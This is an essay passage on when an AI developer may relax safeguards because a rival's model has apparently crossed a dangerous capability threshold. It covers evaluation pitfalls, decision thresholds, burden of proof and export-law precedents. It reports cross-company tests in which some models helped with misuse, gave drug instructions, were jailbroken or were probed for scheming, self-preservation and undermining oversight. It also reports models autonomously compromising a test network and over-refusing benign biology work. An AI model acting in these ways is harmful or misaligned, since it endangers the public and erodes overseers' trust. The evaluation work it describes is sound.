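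Testers can count refusals as failures or exclude them, and either choice can mislead. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of the requests for forbidden hacking help in the company's test set, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Suppose both models could carry out every request they accepted. A tester who counted refusals as failures would score Astra at 8.5% and Sol at 41%, so the model with better safeguards would look much less capable.

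SecureBio's scores on written tests leave out questions a model refuses to answer. Scored this way, GPT-6.2 Astra got about 61% on a virology test on which experts averaged around 22%. This works well if the refused questions are similar to the ones the model answers, but if it refuses mainly the most dangerous questions, the score measures its ability only on the safer ones.

Harmless substitutes for dangerous tasks only partly solve the problem, because filters can block them too. LatchBio, a biology software company, found that models that refused more requests often refused benign work such as designing cancer vaccines, though xAI's Grok 4.6 didn't.

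If a tester can't get a result through the public service, that is only weak evidence that the model lacks the ability, because safeguards may have blocked it. Getting the result despite those safeguards is much stronger evidence that the model has the ability.

### A service that changes during testing

Public services can also change while someone is testing them. In *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, SecureBio reports that the rate at which Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused dangerous biology questions rose by almost 30% within the three months SecureBio took to finish its test, after Google added refusals at the API level. A competitor that tested Gemini before and after the change might have thought the model had got worse at biology.

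A model can change while keeping the same name. An early version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. According to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, a later version completed it in 6 of 10.

A model may behave differently for different customers. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from users flagged as potentially high risk. A competitor's staff who sent hundreds of hacking requests might well get flagged, and would then be testing a more restricted service than most customers use. OpenAI also offers approved security professionals a more permissive version, but a competitor can't count on getting approval. A company's terms of use may also forbid attempts to get around its filters, which would rule out some of the most informative tests.

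Even a version with no safeguards can have hidden abilities that someone with the weights could recover. Princeton CITP's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* describes research on open-weight models trained on DNA and protein sequences. Developers had removed harmful data before training, but the researchers found that harmful knowledge could persist in the models and that common techniques could bring it out. These models are specialised, so the finding may not apply to chatbots. Still, an outsider would need a closed model's weights to look for similar hidden knowledge.

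### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

Rivals can agree to give each other better access. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's released models, publishing the results that August. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 through Anthropic's public API. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Both companies relaxed some external safeguards that would have interfered with the tests, but neither appears to have supplied a version without trained refusals.

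OpenAI ran four groups of tests:

- whether the models put their developer's instructions ahead of a user's;
- whether they resisted jailbreaks, meaning attempts to get around their trained safeguards;
- how often they made up facts;
- whether they schemed or deceived people.

Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 did well on the first group of tests, matching o3's perfect score on one that involved keeping a password secret. They were generally easier to jailbreak than o3 and o4-mini. On the factual tests, they refused to answer up to 70% of the questions.

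Anthropic looked for problems such as excessive flattery, self-preservation and willingness to help with misuse. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reported that GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing than o3 to cooperate with misuse and sometimes gave detailed instructions for making drugs.

This exercise mostly tested what the models tended to do, and OpenAI said it wasn't trying to estimate the likelihood of real-world harm. Instructions for making drugs are evidence about a model's safeguards, but they don't show whether the model could guide a novice through making a biological weapon. Anthropic's tests did touch on one kind of dangerous ability. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other’s AI Models*, the companies looked for capabilities that could undermine safety evaluations and human oversight. Neither company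 could have concluded from the published results that the other's model had crossed a threshold in biology or hacking.

OpenAI also warned that the comparisons weren't exact, because each company had different access to the two sets of models and knew its own models much better. In one set of tests, people had developed manipulative prompts by talking to particular models, and OpenAI replayed those prompts to others. A model could pass because the prompts were tailored to other models, even if it had weaknesses that nobody had looked for.

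The exercise showed that competitors can relax safeguards for each other and publish unflattering results. To test for dangerous capabilities, they would have to share versions that don't refuse requests, which would reveal more of what each company wants to keep from the other. Some later testing of rivals has been one-sided. In June 2026, for example, Anthropic tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on the software flaws at issue in the Fable 5 dispute, but the test covered only one narrow task.

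### What official evaluators can do

AISI can get access that a rival usually can't. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that from 10 to 13 November, several days before the public release, AISI had a version of GPT-6.2 Astra with the hacking safeguards switched off. AISI can also run competing companies' closed models on the same private tests. Digital Watch reported that, after testing GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview, AISI suggested that recent gains in hacking were not limited to one family of models. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic could easily have established that from outside.

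AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes Zero Energy, the institute's hardest simulated company network so far. Unlike The Last Ones, it has strong security and no planted route, so a model has to find its own way through. AISI spent five months building it, with help from the security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

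GPT-6.2 Astra compromised the network in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, and an unrelated technical fault ended the twelfth. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, though AISI said more time, more tokens or different prompts might have helped it. The median successful run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

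Chance is a much less likely explanation for these results than for Kimi K3's single success in ten attempts at The Last Ones. An exact 95% confidence interval for GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate runs from about 74% to 100%. The more important uncertainty is how closely the test resembled a real attack.

A setup error gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than AISI had intended. They had no login details, but in effect they started as an attacker already inside the network. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that automated security controls were running but no security team was watching or responding. The network was also smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users. The runs therefore show that the models can take over a well-secured network from inside, but not whether they could have got in from outside or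 kept a security team from noticing them.

AISI judges that the results support OpenAI's Critical rating for both models, particularly the criterion on new attacks on hardened targets. That criterion requires a complete attack, and the setup error may have let the models skip part of the start, so the evidence is strong but incomplete. OpenAI had already rated GPT-6 Astra as Critical on other evidence. AISI plans to separate the two stages in its next version by starting some runs outside the network and others inside.

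*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, another outside evaluator, describes tests on real software and hardware. Astra solved 39% of the challenges rated Hard, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any rated Elite, the hardest level. Irregular and AISI measured different tasks, so their results don't contradict each other, but a competitor that had read only Irregular's might have concluded that Astra couldn't handle well-defended targets.

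The evidence about Astra is unusually good for a closed model. Its developer, OpenAI, says it has crossed the threshold, and an official evaluator with access to a version without safeguards agrees. This evidence still would not be enough to trigger a clause like OpenAI's, because OpenAI released Astra with strong safeguards. It also does not show whether Anthropic's or Google's models have reached the same level. AISI expects to test other companies' models on Zero Energy but has not yet published a comparison.

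Official evaluators still depend on developers for early access, and they often have little time. SecureBio delivered its preliminary findings four days after first getting GPT-6.2 Astra. AISI had the model for a similarly short time, and a typical successful run on Zero Energy took more than half a day.

### Models that stay inside a company

Outsiders can't test a model that a company keeps to itself, and may not even know it exists. In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic disclosed an internal model called Model 2 that it had no plans to release. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, the company was using it heavily for coding, working with tools and generating data. Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory models it doesn't intend to release.

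Model 2's lead depended on the measure. Mowshowitz notes that it led by only 1.5 points on a general capability index, or about a month of progress. But on a test of how well models could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, it scored 62.8%, against 50.3% for Mythos 5. The older Mythos Preview had scored 54.8% on that test, so scores don't rise steadily with each new model. Anthropic said it was less confident in its assessment than before because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements. If Anthropic has trouble measuring Model 2 with full access, a competitor reading the report can't do much better.

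Mowshowitz also points out that the report didn't treat hacking as one of its core threats. So although the report didn't find that Model 2 had crossed a hacking threshold, this is very weak evidence that the model hadn't.

Disclosure can also come late. The August report covered events only up to 15 July. With reports three to six months apart and a cut-off about a month before each, a model that staff began using just after one cut-off might not be reported for four to seven months, unless the company announced it sooner.

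A model can cross a threshold before anyone outside the company can use it. OpenAI had not yet released Astra when it warned about the model in August 2026, so a criminal could not have switched to it from another company's model. If a competitor had responded by weakening the filters on its own public model, it would have given criminals help they could not get from Astra.

An internal model can still be dangerous because somebody might steal it, an employee might misuse it, or it might act against its developer's wishes. Automated research is the clearest case where release matters little, because a company can speed up its own progress without releasing the model. A competitor might therefore have good reason to worry about an internal model that automates research, but much less reason to cite an internal model's biology skills when setting filters for its own public model.

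### Claims that a rival is about to cross

Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, a forecast about a rival could change Anthropic's own duties. The best evidence for such a forecast is probably a statement from the rival that it has already trained a model that may have crossed the threshold. OpenAI's advance announcements show that such statements are useful but not proof. In June 2025, OpenAI described how it was preparing for more capable models in biology, but the High label it gave ChatGPT agent the next month was only a precaution. Its August 2026 warning about Astra did lead to a finding that the model had crossed the threshold.

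Tests by an outside evaluator before release would be even stronger evidence, if the evaluator could publish the results in time. Results from several of the rival's recent models on a test closely tied to the threshold would also help, especially if the forecaster had correctly predicted earlier results.

A capability lag is much weaker evidence. When AISI estimated how far open-weight models trailed in hacking, it cautioned that the estimate couldn't be used to predict whether those models would repeat the recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

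Even well-informed forecasters get the timing wrong. AISI expected Zero Energy to remain difficult for much longer, but models solved it the first time AISI used it. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July, never succeeded, but Astra, the next model in the test, succeeded in every completed run. Someone extrapolating from Sol's failures would have badly underestimated Astra. A forecaster who assumes that every company will soon make the same jump could just as easily predict progress too early.

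A developer that wants to relax its filters because a rival may cross the threshold also has to forecast whether the rival will release the model and with what safeguards. Suppose the developer thinks there is an 80% chance that the rival's next model will cross the threshold, a 60% chance that the rival will release such a model within six months, and a 30% chance that the released model will lack comparable safeguards. The chance that the public will have a model past the threshold without comparable safeguards within six months is then 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.3, or about 14%. The developer could therefore be right that its rival will probably cross the threshold soon but wrong to expect that criminals will have the capability.

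## How sure should one be, and who should have to prove it?

A developer will almost never be certain that a rival's model has crossed a threshold, so it has to decide how much doubt it can accept. That depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. OpenAI's clause requires the company to "rigorously confirm" a crossing, but doesn't say how probable the crossing must be.

### A rule for relaxing safeguards

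Let p be the probability that the rival has crossed. If the developer relaxes its safeguards and the rival hasn't crossed, the mistake costs A. If the developer keeps its safeguards and the rival has crossed, the needless safeguards cost B. The expected cost of relaxing is (1 − p) × A, and the expected cost of keeping is p × B. Relaxing is the better choice only if

p > A / (A + B)

If relaxing safeguards over a false claim would be 19 times as bad as keeping them despite a true one, the developer should relax them only if it is more than 95% sure the claim is true. If the two mistakes would be equally bad, anything over 50% is enough.

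The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* derives the same rule for criminal trials. If convicting an innocent person is nine times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, a court should be at least 90% sure before it convicts. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* describes similar reasoning among doctors, who may treat malaria even when it isn't very probable but want near certainty before starting chemotherapy.

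Nobody can put exact figures on A and B. In *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making*, Nixon, Momotaz and colleagues (2024) suggest starting from the probability and working out how much worse one error would have to be than the other to change the decision. At a probability of 90%, for example, relaxing makes sense only if a wrong relaxation is less than nine times as bad as a needless safeguard. A safety committee can debate that ratio without first quantifying the harm of a biological attack.

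With the same values of A and B, the bar for a developer's own model is much lower. Adding safeguards needlessly causes a loss of B and wrongly leaving them off causes a loss of A, so the developer should add them once the probability of a crossing exceeds B / (A + B), or 5%. A developer can therefore consistently treat its own model as dangerous at a 10% probability and refuse to treat a rival's as dangerous at 90%. Developers do act on early warnings about their own models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that Google DeepMind added protections to Gemini 2.5 Deep Think after an early alert for chemical and biological risk.

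### What belongs in A and B

A is the extra harm from relaxing safeguards when the rival's model is still below the threshold. It includes attacks that would otherwise have been impossible, and any harm from other companies relaxing their safeguards in response. A is smaller if the rival's model is just below the threshold. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) argues that an open-weight release adds little risk if its capabilities are already cheap and accessible elsewhere, but also that most evaluations fail to compare models systematically with what is already available. A developer shouldn't assume that A is small without making that comparison.

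Besides lost profit, B includes computing costs, staff time and legitimate work that the safeguards block. Constantin reported that OpenAI's new monitoring had a computing overhead of about 20%. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of Anthropic's policy, describes the work behind the company's filters against chemical and biological misuse. Staff had to build the filters into live products, deal with customers whose harmless requests were blocked, decide on exemptions, and make sure that partners selling the models ran the same filters. Karnofsky is unsure whether this was worth the effort, some of which could have gone into other safety work.

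Some benefits of keeping safeguards make B smaller. Williams and colleagues point out that a reputation for safety can attract customers and staff, and that early precautions can prepare a company for regulation. Weakening a safeguard may also increase a company's legal liability, even if the company was right about the rival, because a company that once protected people against a risk can't easily call the harm unforeseeable.

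The answer also depends on whose losses the developer counts. Suppose relaxing safeguards wrongly would do 19 units of harm, only one of them to the developer, while keeping them needlessly would do the developer one unit of harm. The developer would relax them once it was more than 50% sure of the claim if it counted only its own losses, but it should wait until it is 95% sure if it counts everyone's.

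The rule covers only whether the rival has crossed the threshold, which is the first of three steps needed to justify relaxing safeguards. The other two are that the rival lacks equivalent safeguards and that relaxing wouldn't meaningfully increase total risk. If either is false, the developer's safeguards still serve a purpose. Suppose a developer is 95% sure of the crossing, 90% sure that a rival past the threshold lacks equivalent safeguards, and 80% sure that relaxing would then add no meaningful risk. The developer is then only about 68% sure of the whole case (0.95 × 0.9 × 0.8).

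### Why irreversible harm raises the bar

A developer can usually wait and learn more before it relaxes its safeguards. Suppose relaxing them wrongly does 19 units of harm, and keeping them needlessly for a year does one. Under the rule, a developer that is 96% sure should relax. But if another month of testing would settle the question, waiting would do at most a twelfth of a unit of harm. If a mistake during that month would do the full 19 units, the developer should relax immediately only if it is more than 19 / (19 + 1/12), or about 99.6%, sure.

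That calculation assumes that restoring the safeguards wouldn't undo the harm. This is plausible for weapons, since anyone who obtained instructions during the month would still have them. If the harm built up evenly over the year and stopped when the filters came back, a month's mistake would cause only a twelfth of the 19 units of harm, and the bar would stay at 95%.

Quasi-option value is economists' term for the value of what one learns by delaying an irreversible decision. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* uses the example of a forest that a government could clear for farming. The income from farming is known, but the forest's genetic information might prove very valuable, and the government can't preserve the forest after clearing it.

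The same chapter gives two reasons not to wait. Waiting has no value if nobody can learn anything in the meantime, which may be true of a closed model that outsiders can't test. Waiting can also do permanent damage, as with global warming. A careful developer that loses its lead to a careless one might never get it back, and that loss would belong in B.

### How evidence adds up

Suppose, for illustration, that a developer starts out 20% sure that a rival model has crossed the threshold. Its test flags 90% of models that have crossed and 15% of models that haven't. Out of 100 such rival models, 20 have crossed, and the test flags 18 of them. It also flags 12 of the 80 that haven't. So if the test flags a model, the probability that it has crossed is 18/30, or 60%.

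A second, independent test with the same error rates would flag, on average, 16.2 of the 18 true positives and 1.8 of the 12 false positives. The probability after two positives is 16.2/(16.2 + 1.8), or 90%. Each positive result multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.15 = 6, from 1:4 to 6:4 and then to 36:4.

Two positives still don't reach a bar of 95%. A third would raise the probability to 98%, but a negative third result would cut it to about 51%. The starting figure also matters a lot, and the developer may have little basis for choosing it:

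| Starting probability | After one positive | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 24% | 65% | 92% |
| 20% | 60% | 90% | 98% |
| 50% | 86% | 97% | 99.5% |

This multiplication works only if the tests' errors are independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of two security cameras pointing at the same spot. If the first records a passer-by who looks like the defendant, the second probably will too, so the second recording adds very little.

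Two benchmarks can fail in the same way. If the rival's training data contained the questions from both, both scores will be too high. Two written biology tests can share a flaw even if neither has leaked, because a model may know the answers without being much help to a novice in a laboratory. Suppose the second test detects 90% of true crossings, but when the first test has given a false positive, the second does too 60% of the time instead of 15%. A second positive then raises the probability of a true crossing from 60% to only 69%. If the second test always repeats the first one's result, the probability stays at 60%. A laboratory trial would usually add more evidence than another written test.

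Selective reporting also weakens evidence. Suppose a developer runs five independent tests on a rival's model and publishes only two positives. A model that hasn't crossed the threshold has about a 16% chance of testing positive on at least two of the five. A reader who knows only that at least two of the five were positive should therefore put the probability that the model has crossed at about 60%, the same as after one ordinary positive. Readers who see only the two published results might put it at 90%.

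Missing evidence can reverse a conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a reconstruction of the case against Sally Clark, a British woman accused of murdering her two sons. In it, four pieces of evidence raised the estimated probability of guilt from about 8% to 70%. Evidence that one son had been ill, which came out only at the appeal, cut the estimate to less than 0.5%.

Even with full access, OpenAI took several weeks to go from suspecting that Astra had reached the Critical threshold to concluding that it had. A competitor that has seen one or two early results about someone else's model should expect to need more evidence.

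### Watching many rivals

A competitor clause needs only one rival to have crossed, so a developer that watches many rivals gets many chances to make a mistake. Suppose it tests ten models, none of which has crossed, and each test has a 5% false-positive rate. The chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%

If the developer tests each model in biology, hacking and automated research, it makes 30 checks, and the chance rises to about 79%. Retesting every new release would raise it further.

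The developer could demand stronger evidence from each test. A false-positive rate of about 0.5% per model would keep the chance of at least one false alarm across ten models near 5%, but the stricter test would probably miss more true crossings. Alternatively, the developer could give any model that triggers an alarm a second, independent test. If both tests have a 5% false-positive rate, the chance that at least one of the ten models triggers a false alarm on both is about 2.5%.

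These figures assume that false alarms are independent across models. If several rival models have trained on the same leaked questions, their false alarms will tend to occur together. Results showing that five rivals appear to have crossed the threshold at once would look like strong evidence, but one bad test might have caused them all.

### Who has to prove it

Many people would put the burden of proof on the developer that wants to relax its safeguards, because it benefits from the finding and chooses the evidence. *Affirmative safety* (2024) argues more generally that developers of high-risk AI should have to show that their activities keep risks below regulatory limits. *Taking control* (2023) objects that policies built around tests for dangerous capabilities reverse this burden, because they let development continue until the danger has appeared. A developer that invokes a competitor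 clause asks for even more latitude, since its own model may already be past the threshold.

Companies' self-assessments can also be biased. Williams and colleagues warn that cognitive and institutional biases may lead companies to overrate their own safety measures or underrate their competitors', and that competitive pressure can make this worse. Their warning is about safeguards, but a company that wants lighter duties has a similar reason to overrate a rival's abilities.

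Karnofsky's account suggests that such pressure also affects judgements about capability. Under Anthropic's old policy, finding that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have forced the company to pause. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that its models lacked the relevant capabilities, though he doesn't think the company judged unreasonably. Under a competitor clause, a developer would be under pressure to find that a rival's model had them. If the developer says it is 95% sure when 80% would be justified, and A is 19 times B, the expected loss from relaxing its safeguards is almost five times the expected loss from keeping them.

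In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz considers OpenAI's clause reasonable in principle but worries that a company could easily use it as an excuse when it doesn't apply, especially when the competitor is well behind.

One argument for sharing the burden of proof is that rivals control most of the evidence. A rival that disclosed nothing could keep a careful developer from ever proving its case, while a company with no safety framework wouldn't have to prove anything before releasing an unprotected model. Karnofsky warns that burdensome duties with small safety benefits can divert safety staff from more important work, encourage people to follow the letter of a rule while ignoring its purpose, and create a backlash against safety in general.

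These are good objections to a promise to pause development, which was Karnofsky's main concern. They are weaker objections to keeping filters that a company already runs, because that demands much less of the company. *Taking control* concedes that experts don't yet know how to show that an advanced system is safe, so a requirement to prove safety might be impossible to meet. Showing that a rival's model is dangerous is often easier, since a few successful demonstrations under realistic conditions can be strong evidence. If the rival's model is open-weight, the company can run these demonstrations itself.

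Sharing the burden of proof also doesn't produce the missing evidence. If nobody knows what the rival's model can do, the developer must either keep safeguards that may be unnecessary or expose the public to a risk that may be serious. For misuse, a rival's secrecy weakens the argument for relaxing safeguards. If a well-funded competitor can't establish that a model would help someone build a weapon, most criminals can't rely on it either. This reasoning doesn't apply to automated research, which a rival can do in secret.

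Even if the developer has to prove its case, it could be reasonable to require rivals and governments to supply some of the facts. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) similarly makes developers responsible for demonstrating safety, but recommends that governments build the capacity to check their claims. When the facts are still missing, a developer should keep its safeguards if relaxing them by mistake would do much more harm than keeping them unnecessarily, as it would for biological weapons. The argument for sharing the burden of proof is stronger when the safeguard is expensive and the harm would be small and easy to reverse.

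## What should an adequate case contain, and who should check it?

If a developer has to prove that a rival has crossed a threshold, someone has to define what counts as proof. OpenAI and Anthropic don't define it in their policies, but US export law and the EU's Code of Practice both set out the evidence needed for similar decisions.

### Foreign availability in US export law

Export controls require companies to get a government licence before they sell certain products abroad. A control achieves little if the buyer can get an equivalent product from somebody else, so US law lets companies ask the government to lift it. BIS's *Foreign Availability Determination Procedures and Criteria* explains how. BIS is the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls. To lift a control on these grounds, the government has to find that an equivalent product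 is:

- available in fact, because the buyer's country makes it or can get it from a third country;
- from a source outside the United States;
- available in large enough quantities to make the control ineffective;
- of comparable quality in its function, performance, service life and any other feature relevant to the reason for the control.

A company or trade association must support its claim with credible evidence. BIS first decides whether the evidence justifies an investigation. If it does, BIS announces the investigation publicly and collects information from the Defense Department, the State Department and the intelligence agencies. The Commerce Secretary, or an official acting for the Secretary, normally has four months to decide.

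BIS lists the kinds of evidence it has found useful, including advertisements, sales receipts, a sample of the foreign product, and a comparison by an independent laboratory. It warns that one piece of evidence usually isn't enough to meet even one of the four criteria.

In July 2014 SEMI, a trade association for companies that supply chipmakers, claimed that China could already get comparable plasma etching machines, which chipmakers use to cut fine patterns. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) defined the machines by features that an inspector could measure, such as the ability to produce details of 65 nanometres or less. Federal Register (2015) records that BIS then visited a Chinese company that made such machines and a chip factory that used one. In February 2015, almost seven months after SEMI's claim, the Commerce Department announced that foreign availability existed. BIS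 didn't drop the control immediately, but sent the State Department a proposal to remove the machines from a list shared by members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international agreement on export controls.

The president can also keep a control in place for six months despite a positive finding, with a possible extension of 12 months. The government has to use that time to negotiate with the supplying country to end the supply. If the talks fail, BIS lifts the control. Before weakening its own safeguards, an AI developer could similarly ask its rival to add some. That might work with a closed model, but nobody can withdraw an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

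AI models differ from etching machines in ways that make the procedure hard to copy. An inspector can measure a machine's output, but a model's dangerous abilities may appear only after weeks of elicitation. Quantity means little for an open-weight model, because anyone can copy it. The equivalent question for AI is whether people can use the dangerous ability without safeguards, since a closed model might have one that almost no customer can use. Controls on chipmaking machines also aim mainly to limit a foreign military, and what a well-equipped army can do is little guide to what a novice criminal can do. A developer that applies a competitor clause profits from its own decision, unlike the Commerce Department, which doesn't sell etching machines.

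When the Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, Anthropic made a similar argument, saying that other models already had the capability the government was worried about. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the department's directive as the first known use of US export controls of its kind. Under the foreign availability criteria, Anthropic's evidence about GPT-5.5 wouldn't have counted, because OpenAI is an American company. Its evidence about Kimi K2.7 would have counted, but only for the specific demonstration that Kimi reproduced. If the government had defined the controlled item as the whole of Mythos 5, Kimi would have failed the test of comparable quality.

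### Reference models in the EU Code

The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) lets a developer show that its model is safe by comparing it with another one. If the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a suitable reference model, the developer can skip some requirements, such as bringing in independent evaluators or publishing a summary of its report on the model.

The reference model must either have been on the market before the Code came out or have gone through a full risk assessment that found its risks acceptable. The developer also needs "sufficient visibility" into the reference model's design, abilities, tendencies and safeguards. The Code assumes that a developer has this visibility into its own models, but assumes it for another company's model only if the developer has everything it would need to carry out a full risk assessment, including the model's parameters.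 Public weights alone might not be enough, and a rival's published test results almost certainly wouldn't be.

The developer then has to show that its own model scores no higher than the reference model on any relevant benchmark, apart from negligible differences. It must also have no reason to expect new kinds of risk. If it lacks information about the reference model, its safety margin must be wide enough to make up for that.

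The Code's safety margin would be worth copying in a competitor clause, because it makes lighter duties harder to get when a developer knows little about another company's model. Under Anthropic's Appendix A, by contrast, such ignorance usually means Anthropic has no duty to delay.

The benchmark comparison would be much less useful for a competitor clause. The Code's quick tests suit its purpose because a model that does no better than a safe one on a good range of tests probably isn't much more dangerous. A competitor clause requires evidence that a model *is* dangerous, which a high score on a quick test can't establish.

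The Code also gives a developer six months to find another reference model or complete the assessments it skipped if the original reference model turns out not to be safe. That would be far too long for a developer that had wrongly weakened its biology filters because of a rival's model.

### Published proposals

Few published proposals deal directly with claims about competitors. Williams and colleagues argue that companies shouldn't treat comparison with competitors' models as best practice without significant analysis and public discussion. The Frontier Model Forum regards the choice of baseline as an open question and suggests that companies might benefit from agreeing on common practices. It also describes forums where developers voluntarily share information with each other. These could supply some of the facts a developer needs about a rival, though the rival could decline to share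 the most useful ones.

In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) published a policy framework with much more detail about checking. It's advice to governments about how developers should assess their own models, but several parts would also help with claims about a competitor:

- An independent evaluator would see the developer's unredacted risk report, test its most capable models and publish an opinion, including any disagreement.
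- Evaluators would have to declare funding, shareholdings and other conflicts of interest.
- Government agencies could rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random in important cases. This would make it harder for companies to pick whoever asks the least of them.
- Developers would have to publish a system card, a report on a model's abilities and safeguards, when they release a model with materially weaker safeguards than an earlier model of similar or greater ability.

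The system-card rule would cover many uses of a competitor clause, because a developer that relaxed its safeguards on a new model would have to say so. The framework also proposes that regulators hold all covered models of equivalent capability to the same standards. If a rival released a dangerous model without safeguards, the regulator would then be expected to act against the rival rather than let other developers do the same.

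These rules would cover only companies that train very large models and either have more than $500 million a year in AI revenue or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. A smaller company could release a dangerous open-weight model without meeting those conditions, and an American regulator might have little power over a Chinese company even if it met them.

In a July statement about open-weight models, Anthropic called for mandatory safety tests of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, before release. It added that the tests would have to be global to be effective, so even the Chinese government would have to take part. Such tests would remove much of the difficulty of verifying a claim about a rival's model, because the results would already exist. Anthropic thinks limited cooperation with China on biological weapons may be possible, but a developer making a claim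 about a rival today can't rely on that cooperation.

One version of METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) sets a hacking threshold at a model that can solve, half the time, challenges that would take a typical human expert eight hours. METR offers this as an example and doesn't necessarily endorse it. But two evaluators could test a rival's model against that threshold and find out whether they agreed, which would be much harder with a phrase like "meaningful help".

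### A scale of evidence

None of these proposals ranks the evidence that a rival has crossed a threshold. The following scale is a new proposal, from the weakest evidence to the strongest:

| Evidence | What it could justify | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Press claim | Finding out what the rival actually said | Often exaggerates or drops qualifications |
| Rival's self-reported scores | Choosing which tests to run | The rival picked the tests and settings |
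| Independent results on public benchmarks | A rough claim about general ability | Contamination, saturation and few tests of dangerous abilities |
| Held-out tests in the relevant domain, with elicitation matched to a realistic attacker | A provisional finding that the rival has crossed | Outsiders may not be able to spot the evaluator's mistakes |
| The same finding from a second evaluator | Weaker safeguards, if the other conditions below hold | Both evaluators may share a bad assumption |

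Press claims should rank lowest as evidence, even when they come from well-informed people. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026), the researcher Chris McGuire said Moonshot claimed that Kimi K3 was comparable to the best American models, such as Claude Fable, but Moonshot had written that K3 trailed Fable 5.

The idea of matching elicitation to an attacker comes from the EU Code, which tells developers to elicit a model's capabilities at least as well as the people who might misuse it could. Developers have reason to err toward too much effort when they test their own models, because that leads to more caution. When they test a rival's model, too much effort can also mislead. If a company spent millions of dollars retraining a rival's open-weight model until it became dangerous, it would have shown what an attacker with that much money could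 do. That matters if such attackers are the concern, but it's a poor reason to give novices more help.

The tests also have to measure the capability the threshold describes. A realistic attack on a private network might be enough for a hacking threshold, but a threshold about helping novices make biological weapons requires evidence from people doing practical work.

The second evaluator should run its own tests where possible, because repeating a flawed test tends to reproduce the flaw. Repeating the same benchmark can still be informative. CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 21.4% on ExploitBench in its own assessment, while UK AISI and CAISI reported 24% in a joint one. The difference is small next to the 17 points by which GLM-5.2 trailed Opus 4.8, so GLM-5.2 was behind whichever figure is right.

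Strong evidence of ability still isn't enough. The developer should also meet four conditions, some of which have precedents:

| Condition | What the developer should do | Precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Name one threshold, show that the rival has crossed it, and change only the safeguards tied to it | OpenAI limits changes to the affected area of capability |
| Availability | Show that attackers can get and use the rival's model now, without comparable safeguards | BIS's requirement that a product be available in fact |
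| Publication | Publish the methods, the scores, the effort spent on each model and the evaluators' opinions | Anthropic's June framework, for developers' own models |
| Expiry | Restore the safeguards after a fixed period unless new tests support the claim | BIS can review a finding when facts change, but the fixed period is new |

Evidence of availability could resemble what BIS collects. A developer might document that several hosting companies offer the rival's model without filters, that it runs on hardware an ordinary criminal could rent, or that criminals are already using it. A download page alone would show that people can get the model, but it wouldn't show that many attackers could run it.

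A reasonable expiry period might be three months for a closed model and six for an open-weight one, though these figures are judgement calls. A closed model's developer can add filters at any time, as Google did while SecureBio was testing Gemini. Existing copies of an open-weight model keep their abilities, but they can become less dangerous as software companies fix the flaws they can exploit. The evaluator might also discover that the test had leaked. A developer that relaxed its safeguards because of the claim should restore them as soon as it learns that the claim is wrong, even if the period hasn't ended.

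### Z.ai's claim about GLM-5.2

Suppose a developer wanted to relax its safeguards because Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding. On the proposed scale, Z.ai's scores would justify running some tests. CAISI's results on public benchmarks were mixed. On the held-out PortBench, GLM-5.2 did worse than Opus 4.6, which is older than both models Z.ai named, so the claim fails when someone else chooses the coding tests.

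CAISI's result isn't conclusive either, because outsiders can't rerun PortBench. A much more modest claim than Z.ai's, that GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on short hacking tasks, would have fairly strong support, because CAISI and AISI both reached that conclusion with different tests.

Even if Z.ai had been right about coding, its claim would fail the scope condition because Z.ai didn't mention a capability threshold. The developer also couldn't use CAISI's biology results, because CAISI recorded only how willing the model was to answer. GLM-5.2 does much better on availability, as anyone has been able to download it since June.

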